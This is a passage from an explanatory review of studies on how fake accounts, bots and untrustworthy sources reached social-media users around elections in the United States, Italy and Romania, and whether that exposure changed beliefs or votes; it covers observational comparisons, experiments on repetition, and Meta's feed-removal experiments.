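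Nobody can measure how many more people the undetected networks reached. In the test by Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues, most of the fake Facebook accounts survived, so Meta misses a lot. But it found eight networks that had each reached fewer than 1,000 Facebook users. A network as large as Rally Forge would be harder to miss, which suggests that most of the undetected networks were small.

The researchers also depended on Meta to decide which accounts belonged to a network, and Meta gave them only a limited explanation of its method. If some resharers who appeared to be ordinary users were working for Rally Forge, genuine users would account for less of its reach. Meta paid for the research and employed 13 of the 32 authors, but it could not block publication, and three academics had the final say over the text. Any bias is therefore more likely to come from Meta's data than from how the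 researchers reported them.

### Untrustworthy sources, whoever runs them

Fake accounts supply only part of the dubious material on a platform. For *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, another study from the same project, Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026) counted posts from pages, groups, websites and public accounts that had repeatedly published misinformation. Most of these sources had not been accused of hiding their identity. The average user saw relatively little of this content, and exposure was highly concentrated.

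*Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026), by Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, who studies misinformation there, gives detailed figures. Untrustworthy sources supplied 1.1 percent of what the median user saw on Facebook and 0.1 percent on Instagram. But 53 million Facebook accounts, or 23 percent, received nearly 80 percent of the content from these sources. On average, each of these accounts saw about 13 times as much of it as each of the others. For the most exposed 2.5 percent, almost 6 million accounts, untrustworthy sources supplied about 60 percent of the political and social content from pages and groups.

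Posts from the deceptive networks made up 0.3 percent of the political content that their viewers saw. Political content was less than a tenth of everything those viewers saw, so the networks' posts were less than 0.03 percent of the total. The median user saw dozens of times as much content from openly run sources with a record of publishing falsehoods.

The 1.1 percent could be too high or too low. It includes every post from an untrustworthy source, even accurate ones. But a source counted as untrustworthy only if Meta's fact-checkers had caught it at least twice, and they published only about 300 American fact-checks in January 2020. Rizoiu therefore argues that the result shows only that exposure to detected repeat offenders was rare. He cites an estimate that unflagged misleading posts about COVID vaccines had 46 times the total impact of the posts that fact-checkers caught. That estimate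 covers one subject and measures impact, not views, so it can't be used to correct the 1.1 percent, but it shows how much a count of flagged material can miss.

The figures also come from an unusual period. From about early November 2020, Meta applied 63 emergency measures to reduce the flow of falsehoods. According to one estimate, these cut the share of untrustworthy content in ordinary feeds by about 24 percent. Meta ended its American fact-checking programme in April 2025, and Rizoiu reports that Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues acknowledge that exposure could now rise considerably.

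### Earlier studies of Twitter and web browsing

Studies of the 2016 election had already found that a small share of users accounted for most exposures. Nir Grinberg and colleagues (2019) estimated what Twitter users saw from the accounts they followed. According to Budak and colleagues, 1 percent of users in that study accounted for 80 percent of exposures to links from dubious websites, and these links made up 6.7 percent of the political links that users saw. A similar estimate for the Internet Research Agency's tweets is that 1 percent of users accounted for 70 percent of exposures and 10 percent accounted for 98 percent.

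Other researchers recorded the websites that volunteers visited. Andrew Guess and colleagues found that 490 untrustworthy sites received 5.9 percent of Americans' visits to news sites around the 2016 election. The fifth of Americans with the most conservative reading habits made 62 percent of the visits to those sites. Jeffrey Hancock and colleagues did a similar study in 2020 with 1,151 adults and more than 7.5 million website visits. They found that 26 percent of Americans had visited at least one untrustworthy site, down from 44 percent in 2016, and that Facebook had sent fewer people to such sites.

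Browsing records show actual visits, so exposure doesn't have to be guessed from follower lists. However, they miss people who read a false headline in a feed without clicking, and they usually miss phone apps. The Facebook data include both, which may partly explain why exposure looks less concentrated there, with nearly 80 percent of it spread over 23 percent of users instead of 1 percent. Resharing among friends could also spread such posts to people who would never have followed the source.

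### Do averages mislead?

Budak and colleagues argue that public debate greatly overstates how much false and extreme content people see. Commentators quote large totals without saying how much else people saw. For example, *The New York Times* reported that a deceptively edited video of Joe Biden had more than 17 million views across social media. The 20 most viewed Facebook posts in the United States in early 2023 had 776 million views in total, but that was only 0.04 percent of what Americans saw on the platform. Fake news sites make up about 0.1 percent of Americans' media consumption, including television. Americans estimate that 65 percent of the news they see on social media is misinformation.

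One objection is that a low average doesn't show how much the most exposed people see. Budak and colleagues agree, and they want regulators and the public to hold platforms accountable for exposure among those people. Nyhan co-wrote their review and both 2026 studies, so the three papers are not independent, but their critics also accept that exposure is concentrated.

Researchers still disagree about what heavy exposure does to people who seek it out. Magdalena Wojcieszak, a co-author of both 2026 studies, says in the University of Warsaw's *Content exposure on social media* that people who encounter untrustworthy content already hold strong views, which may be why they look for it. If so, the content will change few votes, just as Brody's nearly certain voters hardly respond to new evidence. But people can do harm without changing their minds. Someone who already distrusts vaccines may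 refuse one after months of such posts, and someone who believes an election was stolen may threaten the officials who ran it. Committed users also spread the material to other people. About 2 million resharers gave the three largest networks most of their audience.

Other critics think the averages themselves are too low. Yang, Hindman and Davis (2023) point out that most earlier studies of Facebook counted links and ignored pictures. They found misinformation in nearly one in four political image posts just before the 2020 election. This is a share of posts, so a misleading picture that nobody sees counts as much as one that a million people see. The objection about pictures applies less to the Meta data, which include every type of post, although fact-checkers may still miss more pictures than links.

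Recent European figures are higher still. A group led by the fact-checking organization Science Feedback measured misinformation in a sample of posts, giving more weight to posts with more views. PPC Land's *TikTok leads platforms in misinformation exposure, new EU study reveals* reports first results of about 20 percent on TikTok, 13 percent on Facebook and 11 percent on X. By October 2025 the TikTok figure was about 25 percent, according to Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe*.

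These percentages cover only posts about health, climate change, migration, the war in Ukraine and national politics. If such posts made up a tenth of what people saw on Facebook, 13 percent of them would be 1.3 percent of all the posts people saw, close to the American figure of 1.1 percent. The two studies used different definitions in different years, so the match could be a coincidence, but both figures can easily be true of the same platform.

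The right denominator depends on the question. False content's share of all the content people see shows how large a part it plays in their online lives. To judge whether fake accounts could have influenced an election, it would be more useful to know their share of the political content that undecided voters saw. Neither Meta study reports that figure.

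## Comparing the beliefs and votes of exposed and unexposed people

Once researchers know who saw posts from fake accounts, they can check whether those people believe more falsehoods than everyone else, or voted differently. The results are hard to interpret because people who saw the deceptive networks on Facebook were older, more conservative and more exposed to untrustworthy sources than other users. Their beliefs and votes would have differed even if the networks had never posted anything.

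### How a difference can appear without an effect

Suppose that 10,000 people judge whether ten news claims are true. Those who distrust the mainstream press get five right on average, and everyone else gets seven. A fake network reaches 1,000 of the 10,000, and 800 of these distrust the press. Its posts have no effect on anyone, but the 1,000 viewers average 5.4 correct answers. Of the 9,000 who saw nothing, 2,700 distrust the press, so this group averages 6.4. A researcher who compared the two groups would find that viewers did one point worse, and might blame the network.

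Researchers usually correct for this by reweighting the unexposed group until it resembles the exposed one. If each of the 2,700 distrustful people counts 2.67 times and each of the other 6,300 counts 0.29 times, the unexposed group also becomes 80 percent distrustful. Its average falls to 5.4 and the gap disappears. If the posts had lowered scores by 0.2, a gap of 0.2 would remain.

Reweighting works only for traits that the researchers measured. If more of the viewers skimmed headlines and no survey asked about that, the reweighted comparison would still show a gap that looked like an effect of exposure. An unmeasured trait can also hide a real effect, for example if the viewers were unusually interested in politics and therefore better informed to begin with.

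### Two networks before and after adjustment

Appel and colleagues compared exposed and unexposed people among 72,962 Facebook and Instagram users who had agreed to answer surveys and share data about their activity. They measured how well people told true claims from false ones, whether they thought the 2020 election was legitimate, and how often they clicked on partisan news on Facebook. They included only networks whose posts at least 500 participants had viewed between 24 September and 3 November 2020. Only two qualified, the Kosovo network with the hacked comedy page and one based in North Macedonia, and both were run for profit. Rally Forge, which had the widest reach of all, did not qualify.

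Before any adjustment, participants who had seen or engaged with either network tended to be worse at telling true claims from false ones, and they were more likely to click on partisan news. The researchers then reweighted the other participants to match them on eight groups of earlier traits: demographics, ideology, voting history, general attitudes, Facebook habits, media trust, political participation, and previous exposure to untrustworthy sources and partisan news. Most of the differences shrank to almost nothing. These are the adjusted differences between people who saw each network and people who didn't, in the units of the study:

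| Network | Outcome | Adjusted difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosovo | Telling true from false | −0.022 | −0.048 to 0.005 |
| Kosovo | Belief that the election was legitimate | 0.003 | −0.022 to 0.027 |
| Kosovo | Partisan news clicks | 0.002 | 0.000 to 0.004 |
| North Macedonia | Telling true from false | −0.048 | −0.096 to 0.001 |
| North Macedonia | Belief that the election was legitimate | −0.040 | −0.081 to 0.001 |
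| North Macedonia | Partisan news clicks | 0.000 | −0.004 to 0.005 |

Appel and colleagues also estimated the same outcomes for participants who had engaged with the posts. Of the twelve estimates in total, two were statistically significant at the 5 percent level. People who engaged with the Kosovo network clicked on slightly more partisan news. People who engaged with the North Macedonian network were slightly more likely to think the election legitimate, the opposite of what critics of such networks fear.

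The researchers do not interpret this as an effect or as proof that there was none. Their sensitivity analysis, which tests how strong an unmeasured trait would have to be to overturn a result, showed that the estimates were highly vulnerable to such traits. For example, Republicans over 45 who approved of Trump and distrusted the media, all traits the researchers measured, were more likely both to click on the North Macedonian posts and to doubt the election. There are probably other traits like these that they did not measure. The comparison of factual knowledge also included only 1,067 viewers of the North Macedonian network, and two of its intervals only just include zero.

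The adjustment could also remove a real effect. Some participants may have been reading pages like these for years, and any damage done before September 2020 would count as a trait they already had. The study can therefore detect only the effect of six weeks of additional posts.

### Russian accounts on Twitter in 2016

Researchers can rule out more explanations for a difference between exposed and unexposed people if they interview the same people more than once. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) did this for the 2016 US election in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*. The polling firm YouGov surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users in April 2016 and again later in the campaign, up to late October, then asked them after the election how they had voted. The researchers collected all 1.2 billion tweets that the accounts these people followed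 had posted or retweeted in the eight months before the vote, and used Twitter's own list of Russian accounts to pick out the tweets from those accounts.

In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent's timeline received about 4 posts a day from the Russian accounts, 35 from politicians and 106 from national news media. The median respondent received none from the Russian accounts. People who called themselves strong Republicans received about nine times as many posts from these accounts as Democrats or independents. Most of these posts arrived through retweets by ordinary accounts, as on Facebook.

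Eady and colleagues measured the change between April and October in each person's general ideology and position on eight issues, such as the border wall and tariffs on China. They also measured how far apart people thought Clinton and Trump were. They then tested whether people with more Russian posts in their timelines had changed more. Two of the estimates were statistically significant, about as many as chance would produce, and neither indicated greater polarization. None was significant after a correction for the number of tests.

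Comparing people with themselves over time removes the influence of all traits that stay the same, including age, party and long-held distrust of the press, but not of traits that make people change in different ways. Republicans who disliked Trump during the primaries might have come round to him by October whatever was in their timelines, and they would also have followed more accounts that retweeted Russian posts. This confounding would make the posts look effective, so it can't explain why the researchers found no effect.

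A study of 1,496 people can miss a small effect, and Eady and colleagues calculated how large a missed effect could be. For 17 of their 18 outcomes, they could reject any relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations. This rules out large effects, but effects in political persuasion are typically much smaller. They cite a large field experiment in which targeted television advertisements changed opinions on issues by about 0.01 standard deviations.

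The limit on the possible effect on votes is tighter. Their best estimate is that the Russian posts lowered Trump's vote among respondents by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90 percent interval from a loss of 1.15 points to a gain of 0.78. Elsewhere they put the upper limit just under 0.7 points. They compare this with Trump's 0.77-point margin in Wisconsin, which they describe as his narrowest. His margins in Michigan and Pennsylvania were smaller, but Clinton needed to win all three states, so Wisconsin's margin is still the right one to use.

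The result is stronger than the comparison makes it look. A gain of 0.78 points means that fewer than eight in every 1,000 Twitter users switched to Trump because of the posts. Each switch moves the margin by two votes, so the margin among Twitter users would shift by almost 1.6 points. But only about 21 percent of American adults used Twitter. If they voted at the same rate as other adults, the margin in the whole electorate would shift by about 0.3 points, less than half of Wisconsin's margin. This assumes that Wisconsin resembled the country as a whole, which might be wrong if the Russian accounts concentrated on it.

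The study's main weakness is that about 15 respondents accounted for 70 percent of exposures. They were mostly committed Republicans, who could hardly become more likely to vote for Trump. The study therefore gives a good idea of what the campaign did to the people it reached, but shows much less about what the same posts would have done to undecided voters. It also covers only Twitter, and provides no evidence about the effects of the emails that Russian hackers stole and leaked.

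### The same accounts a year later

Bail, Guay and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's impact on the political attitudes*, studied a later period with a smaller exposed group. For a different project, they had surveyed 1,239 Republicans and Democrats who used Twitter at least three times a week, first in October 2017 and again in November. Twitter then gave them the identities of 4,256 Russian accounts, so they could tell who had interacted with one between the surveys. They counted liking, retweeting or following a Russian account, or having a friend who mentioned one, as interactions.

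The study measured six outcomes: how warmly people rated the other party, whether they would mind having its members as relatives or colleagues, their self-described ideology, their views on ten political statements, how many political accounts they followed, and how many of those accounts belonged to their own side. Interacting with the Russian accounts was not significantly associated with any of these outcomes. People who followed mostly politicians of their own party were the most likely to interact with the accounts, and had the least room to become more partisan.

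Although 19 percent of the sample interacted with a Russian account, only a few did so for the first time between the two surveys. The researchers excluded anyone who had interacted with one earlier, because they had no survey answers from before that first contact. This left 44 exposed people to compare with 1,106 others. A simple comparison between groups of these sizes reliably detects only differences of about 0.43 standard deviations or more. If people's ratings of the other party typically changed by 20 points out of 100 between the surveys, the study would quite often have missed an eight-point shift caused by the Russian accounts.

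Bail and colleagues partly made up for this with YouGov's records of how people described their own ideology between February 2016 and April 2018. The records covered 213 exposed people, enough to detect an effect of about 0.21 standard deviations. Bail and colleagues again found no effect, even among the 67 people who had interacted with the accounts at least three times. This check covers only one outcome, measured on a five-point scale. They say they can't tell whether the accounts influenced the 2016 election, and their sample leaves out independents, who may be easier to persuade than partisans.

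Not all studies of these accounts have null results. *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* describes a working paper in which Twitter users changed the frequency and tone of their tweets after the agency's bots contacted them. The working paper reports these changes as correlational. The bots may not have caused them, because someone who is getting more involved in politics will tweet more and will also be more likely to attract a political bot.

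### How many people a story must reach

The width of these intervals matters because elections can be close. Suppose that three million people vote in a state and one candidate wins by 0.77 points, or 23,100 votes, roughly as in Wisconsin in 2016. To overturn the result, a false story must switch about 11,550 votes, because each switch narrows the margin by two. The number of people the story must reach is 11,550 divided by the persuasion rate, the share of those reached who switch because of the story.

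| Persuasion rate | Reach needed for a 0.77-point margin | Reach needed for a 0.1-point margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02% (one extra television advertisement) | 58 million | 7.5 million |
| 0.7% (targeted campaign advertisements) | 1.65 million | 214,000 |
| 5% | 231,000 | 30,000 |

Allcott and Gentzkow took the first rate from research on television. The second comes from a pooled analysis of advertising experiments, cited by Eady and colleagues, that found an average effect of 0.7 points, which was not distinguishable from zero. At the second rate, the story would have to reach more than half the voters in the state.

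Most real audiences include people who already support the candidate a story favours, and the story can't win them over. If they make up three quarters of the audience, the story must reach four times as many people as it would with no such supporters in the audience, or 6.6 million in a state with three million voters. A story that only persuades opponents to stay at home moves the margin by one vote instead of two for each person persuaded, so it must reach twice as many people.

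Rally Forge's posts appeared on the screens of about 5 percent of adult Facebook users. The same share of this state's voters would be about 160,000 people. If 0.7 percent of them switched candidates, the margin would move by about 2,200 votes, a tenth of what was needed to overturn the result. About 7 percent of the people who saw the posts would have had to switch, and most of them saw only a few.

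The last column of the table is less reassuring, because a story that reaches 214,000 persuadable people could decide an election with a margin of a tenth of a percentage point. No study in this section is precise enough to detect an effect that small. But many other things, including the weather, could also decide an election that close.

Allcott and Gentzkow instead calculated how persuasive fake news would have to be to change the result. They estimated that the average adult saw and remembered about 1.14 of the false stories in their collection. Even if every story had favoured Trump, each would have needed to shift votes about 17 times as much as a television advertisement to account for his margin of victory in Wisconsin. If people remembered nearly three stories each, the upper end of the survey's margin of error, the figure would fall to about seven times, which is less implausible.

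Their survey also gives a reason to doubt that the stories worked on late deciders, the voters who mattered most. On average, people were 16 points more likely to believe a headline if it favoured their own candidate. This gap was about ten points smaller among those who made up their minds in the last three months, after allowing for other traits. None of this evidence compares voters who saw the stories with voters who didn't, so it can show how large an effect is plausible but can't rule one out.

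### Obama voters who left the Democrats

*Could "fake news" have helped determine the outcome*, by Richard Gunther, Erik Nisbet and Paul Beck in The Conversation, reaches a much more alarming conclusion, based on a YouGov survey of 1,600 Americans from December 2016. The researchers concentrated on the 585 respondents who had voted for Barack Obama in 2012, hoping to isolate what had driven some of these voters away from the Democrats. Of this group, 77 percent voted for Clinton.

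The survey asked about three false claims. Among the Obama voters, 12 percent thought it was definitely or probably true that Clinton was seriously ill, 20 percent that she had approved weapons sales to jihadists, and 8 percent that the Pope had endorsed Trump. Of those who believed none of the claims, 89 percent voted for Clinton, compared with 61 percent of those who believed one and 17 percent of those who believed two or three.

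Gunther and colleagues then used regression to control for gender, race, age, education, ideology, party and views on the economy. These factors explained 38 percent of the variation in who defected from the Democrats, and belief in the false claims explained a further 14 percent. After they also controlled for how much people liked each candidate, believers were still 3.3 times as likely to defect. The Daily Herald reported the study's estimate that the false stories had dissuaded about 4 percent of Obama's 2012 supporters from voting for Clinton. In Wisconsin, where Obama won about 1.6 million votes in 2012, that would be about 65,000 people, almost three times Trump's margin.

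The survey can't support that number because it took place after the election and asked about belief and voting at the same time. A man who turned against Clinton in the summer over her emails might well tell an interviewer in December that she was probably ill as well. The analysis would then count his belief as a cause of his decision when it was a result. Gunther and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and say the survey can't prove that the stories caused the defections.

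The ratings of the candidates don't solve the problem, since people gave them in the same interview. A rating out of 100 is also a rough measure of dislike, as two people who both score Clinton at 30 may not dislike her equally. Willingness to believe the worst about her is a further sign of dislike, so it would help to predict defection even if the false claims had persuaded nobody.

The survey never measured whether people had encountered the stories. Allcott and Gentzkow found that some people say they saw and believed invented headlines that never circulated. Some of the Obama voters who believed in the Pope's endorsement may likewise have first heard of it in the interview. The study does rule out age, education or party alone as the explanation for the link between false beliefs and defection, but it does not establish whether the beliefs or the defection came first.

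### Two language groups in northern Italy

Researchers can get closer to identifying the effect of exposure by finding an instrument, which is something that changes people's exposure but has nothing to do with their politics. Cantarella, Fraccaroli and Volpe (2023) used language as an instrument in *Does fake news affect voting behaviour?*. In Trentino-Alto Adige, a region on the Austrian border, some people speak Italian and others German, and few are fluent in both. False stories about the 2018 Italian election circulated in Italian, so Italian speakers were more likely to see them.

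The researchers compared 2013 with 2018 in each municipality. They measured exposure by counting likes for Facebook pages that spread fake news. For the outcome, they scored each party's Facebook posts for populist language, set the score of the League, the most populist party in 2018, to 1, and gave each vote the score of the party that received it. They predicted exposure from each municipality's share of Italian speakers in 1971, when nobody could have chosen where to live because of the politics of 2018.

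They estimate that every 1,000 additional likes for fake news pages brought populist parties 145 votes. A simpler analysis that ignored language gave a similar figure of 124. Most of the growth in the populist vote had other causes, since that vote also rose sharply where few people followed such pages.

The method rules out the explanation that most weakens the American studies, that people who already favoured populists sought out false stories. But it assumes that, without fake news, the populist vote would have changed by the same amount among Italian and German speakers. Each additional Italian speaker in a municipality was associated with about 0.54 more likes, and each like with 0.145 more votes, so populists gained about eight more votes per 100 Italian speakers than per 100 German speakers. The analysis attributes this whole difference to fake news, which is correct only if the assumption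 holds.

Italian speakers also watched Italian television, heard the national party leaders in their own language, and read Italian newspapers' coverage of migration. German speakers had a party of their own, the Südtiroler Volkspartei, to which many of them were loyal. Any of these differences could have made the two groups' votes change differently after 2013. Cantarella and colleagues argue that both groups are equally open to populism and that their incomes and education followed similar paths, but they accept that the assumption of parallel trends can't be tested. The usual check is to compare the groups' trends before 2013, but that isn't possible here because the Five Star Movement didn't exist at the 2008 election and the League was a different kind of party.

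In 2019 the same three researchers published a working paper on the same region and election, using the same general approach, and found a negligible effect that was not statistically significant. Because the estimate changed from negligible to clearly positive between versions, it probably depends on how they measured exposure and populism. I would treat 0.145 as the upper end of what fake news could have done in that region. The estimate also covers pages that published false stories, whoever ran them, so it doesn't isolate the contribution of bots.

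### Romania's annulled election

In 2024 a suspected online campaign led Romania's Constitutional Court to annul the whole presidential election. Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate whom most polls had put in single digits, had won the first round on 24 November with about 23 percent of the vote. The court ruled on 6 December, two days before the run-off, and relied on intelligence documents that President Klaus Iohannis had declassified that week.

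The documents described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that had become very active in the two weeks before the vote. They also described payments to influencers who promoted Georgescu, although he had declared no campaign spending. The court concluded that opaque use of digital technology and undeclared funding had distorted the election. The documents did not estimate how many Romanians had changed their vote because of the campaign. In January 2025 the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, said that courts should not annul elections based on classified intelligence alone.

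Georgescu finished about 350,000 votes ahead of the third-placed candidate. If the campaign put him in the run-off, it must have won him roughly that many votes, or about half as many if all of them would otherwise have gone to the third-placed candidate. At a persuasion rate of 0.7 percent, winning 350,000 votes would require an audience of 50 million, but Romania has only 19 million people. At 5 percent, it would require seven million, which is conceivable for TikTok there.

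The higher rate is more believable for Georgescu than it would be for Clinton or Trump. American voters had known both for decades, while many Romanians were hearing of Georgescu for the first time, and people with no settled opinion are the easiest to sway. But his being new to so many voters also makes it hard to separate the effect of the fake accounts from other influences. Genuine users also shared his videos, and many voters were angry with the governing parties. To isolate the effect of the 25,000 fake accounts, researchers would need to know which voters had seen the videos, which of those views the accounts had caused, and whom the same voters had favoured beforehand.

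The court barred Georgescu from the new election, held in May 2025. George Simion, another far-right candidate, won about 41 percent in the first round and then lost the run-off to Nicușor Dan, the mayor of Bucharest. This suggests that demand for such a candidate didn't depend on one TikTok campaign, but the annulment may have won Simion votes from people who thought it was unjust. Eady and colleagues raise a similar possibility about the Russian campaign of 2016 in the United States, that its largest effect was to convince Americans that it had worked.

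## Experiments that change what people see

Random assignment avoids the confounding that complicates comparisons between exposed and unexposed people. If chance decides who sees a claim, the two groups will be alike on average, even in traits that nobody measured, so any later difference in belief must come from the claim or from luck. Psychologists have long run such experiments by showing people claims in laboratories and online surveys. In experiments on social media, researchers have mostly removed content instead.

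### Repeated claims seem truer

Repetition matters a great deal in the models. In Azzimonti and Fernandes's model, for example, 25 posts from one bot count as 25 pieces of evidence. Psychologists have tested how people respond to repetition. In a typical experiment, participants read statements whose truth they are unlikely to know, and later rate the truth of a second set that mixes some of the same statements with new ones. They tend to rate the repeated statements as truer, which is called the illusory truth effect. The usual explanation is that familiar statements are easier to process, and people mistake this ease for a sign of truth.

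Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. On average, repetition raised truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations, with a 95 percent interval of 0.30 to 0.44. They had already adjusted this figure downwards, because small studies that found no effect seemed to be missing from the literature. The results varied a lot between studies:

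| What varied | Condition | Effect of repetition | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Trivia and similar statements | 0.41 | 0.33 to 0.48 |
| Material | News headlines | 0.17 | 0.01 to 0.34 |
| Delay before rating | None | 0.46 | 0.35 to 0.56 |
| Delay before rating | More than a week | 0.25 | 0.06 to 0.44 |
| Task at first reading | Just reading | 0.47 | 0.34 to 0.60 |
| Task at first reading | Judging whether it is true | 0.10 | −0.03 to 0.23 |
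| Cue at first reading | None | 0.43 | 0.36 to 0.50 |
| Cue at first reading | A sign that it is false | −0.18 | −0.33 to −0.03 |

The figure for headlines, the most relevant to fake news, is less than half the overall average. Ye and colleagues suggest that the look of a social media post may make readers more cautious. Repetition increased belief in true statements about as much as in false ones, so it should also make people more likely to believe an accurate report that many outlets carry.

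Psychologists disagree about whether repetition makes obviously absurd claims seem truer. Ye and colleagues cite experiments in which it did not reliably do so for extremely implausible statements, while Bowes and Fazio (2026), in *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?*, cite others in which it did so even for highly implausible ones. Knowing the facts does not seem to protect people much from the effect of repetition, which also persists when researchers pay participants to be accurate.

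Most experiments repeat a statement only once or twice. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people trivia statements up to 27 times. Perceived truth kept rising, but the second encounter added the most and each later one added less. The curve was roughly logarithmic, so going from 9 encounters to 27 adds only about as much as going from 1 to 3. A model that gives every copy of a claim equal weight will therefore exaggerate the influence of a single very active bot.

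### How long the effect lasts

In *The Trajectory of Truth*, Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021) had people read statements, then rate the truth of repeated and new statements immediately, a day, a week and a month later. Across the four intervals, the average rating was 4.52 for repeated statements and 4.14 for new ones. The gap shrank over time, but repeated statements still seemed truer after a month. A false story from September could therefore have some effect on an election in November, but probably a small one unless people kept seeing it.

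Ye and colleagues' comparison of delays is less clear. Their estimate for delays of more than a week is about half their estimate for no delay, but it isn't significantly different from their estimate for delays within the same day. Studies with long delays may also differ from the others in what they showed people.

People who judged a statement's truth when they first read it were much less affected by repetition, although other research suggests that this protection fades after about two days. People scrolling through a feed probably read without judging, like the other participants, so repetition would affect them more than it affects people in experiments that ask for this judgement.

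General warnings that some statements might be false made no significant difference. Brody and Meier's aware voters remove most of the bias once they know that false stories are circulating, but they also know which way the stories lean. The experiments give little reason to think that a general warning would be enough for people to do the same. Specific corrections worked far better. When researchers told participants afterwards which statements were false, participants rated those statements as less true than new ones. Only seven estimates support this finding, and the five estimates for a simple "false" label showed no reliable effect.

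### Fake votes, likes and followers

Bots can also make a post look popular. The best-known field experiment on fake popularity is *Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013). The researchers randomly chose some of about 101,000 comments on a news website and gave each one fake up-vote as soon as it appeared. The next reader was 32 percent more likely to vote the comment up, and its final score was 25 percent higher on average. The researchers also gave some comments a fake down-vote, but other users' up-votes offset it.

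One fake vote can therefore attract real ones, as buyers of fake engagement hope. But a reader may vote for a comment because they found it funny or already agreed with it, so the experiment provides little evidence about belief.

Experiments with false political posts give less reason to think that buying likes makes people more willing to share a post. In *Why do people spread false information online?* (2020), the psychologist Tom Buchanan showed participants false posts with either many or few signs that other people had engaged with them (likes, in the study set on Instagram). Across four studies with 2,634 participants, the number of these signs made no difference to how willing people said they were to share the posts. People were most willing to share posts that they thought were probably true or that fitted their existing attitudes. The studies did not measure actual sharing, and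 a friend's like might influence people more than a number beneath a stranger's post.

The apparent source matters more. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* describes an experiment that showed people statements as headlines in a layout like Facebook's. Some headlines carried the name and logo of a real, trusted news outlet, some carried those of an invented outlet, and some had no source. People believed headlines from the trusted outlet more, and repetition increased belief further. A fake account that copies a respected newspaper's name could benefit from both effects.

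Fake followers can also lend authority. In a 2017 study, Kevin Munger used accounts he ran by hand to reply to Twitter users who had directed a racist slur at someone, asking them to stop. He varied the apparent race of the account's owner and bought followers for some of the accounts. Only replies from accounts that appeared to belong to a white man with many followers significantly reduced the use of the slur. This was a change in public behaviour, and the users' beliefs may not have changed.

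### Researchers who ran their own bots

If one very active account has a limited effect, an operator might do better with several. Mønsted, Sapieżyński and colleagues tested this in *Evidence of complex contagion of information in social media* (2017), using a network of coordinated bots on Twitter that spread harmless messages. They compared two explanations of how people come to pass a message on. In simple contagion, each exposure has the same independent chance of success, whoever it comes from. If that chance is 2 percent, five exposures give

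1 − 0.98⁵ = 9.6 percent

whether they come from five accounts or one. In complex contagion, the chance depends on how many different accounts have shared the message, so five accounts will do better than one account posting five times.

The complex model fitted the data better. This agrees with Azzimonti and Fernandes's simulations, in which ten less active bots produced more polarization than two very active ones. The finding also gives bot operators a reason to run many accounts. But the experiment measured whether people repeated a harmless message, and getting them to do that is much easier than changing a political belief.

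Another experiment found that people can move away from a bot's opinions. In *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (2018), Bail and colleagues paid Republicans and Democrats to follow a Twitter bot for a month. It retweeted politicians, commentators and media organizations from the other side. Republicans who followed the liberal bot became substantially more conservative. Democrats who followed the conservative bot became slightly more liberal, but the change was not statistically significant. Bail and colleagues later reused the project's surveys to study the Russian accounts.

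The averaging models in the earlier sections would predict the wrong direction here, because in them people always move towards the accounts they listen to. However, the participants knew they were following a bot and were paid to do so, whereas a social bot usually poses as someone on the user's own side.

For ethical reasons, none of these researchers used bots to spread false political claims among unsuspecting voters. Removing false content raises fewer objections, and Meta allowed academics to try it on Facebook and Instagram.

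### Removing repeat offenders from the feed

The study by Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues that measured how rarely most users saw untrustworthy sources also included an experiment with nearly 16,000 consenting users. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, the researchers removed posts by untrustworthy sources from the feeds of a randomly chosen half. They again counted a source as untrustworthy if it had at least two strikes from Meta's fact-checkers.

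Exposure through the feed fell by about 70 percent on both platforms, but total exposure fell by less. According to the trade magazine AdNews, average daily views of posts from these sources fell from 5.6 to 2.6 per participant on Facebook and from 22.9 to 10.6 on Instagram, a drop of about 54 percent on each. The difference is presumably due to views outside the feed, for example when people visited a page directly.

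The researchers registered ten outcomes for each platform in advance, including belief in false claims, the ability to tell true claims from false ones, polarization, trust in the media and attitudes to the election. None changed by a statistically significant amount, even among participants who had seen the most of this content beforehand, although the estimates for that group are less precise.

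If the participants were evenly divided between the two platforms, each comparison involved two groups of about 4,000. A simple test on groups that size will reliably detect a difference of about 0.06 standard deviations, whereas the study of Russian accounts on Twitter by Eady and colleagues could rule out only effects above 0.2. But 0.06 is still about six times the effect on issue opinions in the television advertising experiment that Eady and colleagues cited, so the platform experiment could have missed effects of a size that is normal in politics.

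Three companion experiments from the same project also changed what people saw, and found little change in attitudes:

* Replacing the ranked feed with a chronological one increased content from untrustworthy sources on Facebook by 69 percent, from an average of 2.6 percent of the feed, according to Scimex's *Facebook and Instagram 'echo chambers' may not be driving our political polarisation*.
* Removing all reshared posts reduced such content by 31 percent. It also left people knowing less about the news, since reshares carry a lot of accurate reporting.
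* Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, reduced posts from politically similar sources by about a third for some of 23,377 users. Belief in false claims stayed the same.

The chronological feed experiment is the most informative of these about fake news because it tested an increase in untrustworthy posts. But it also changed almost everything else in the feed, and people spent much less time on the platforms. These changes could have cancelled out an effect of the extra untrustworthy posts. All four experiments also took place in the same three months on one company's platforms, so they are not four independent confirmations.

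### Objections to the removal experiment

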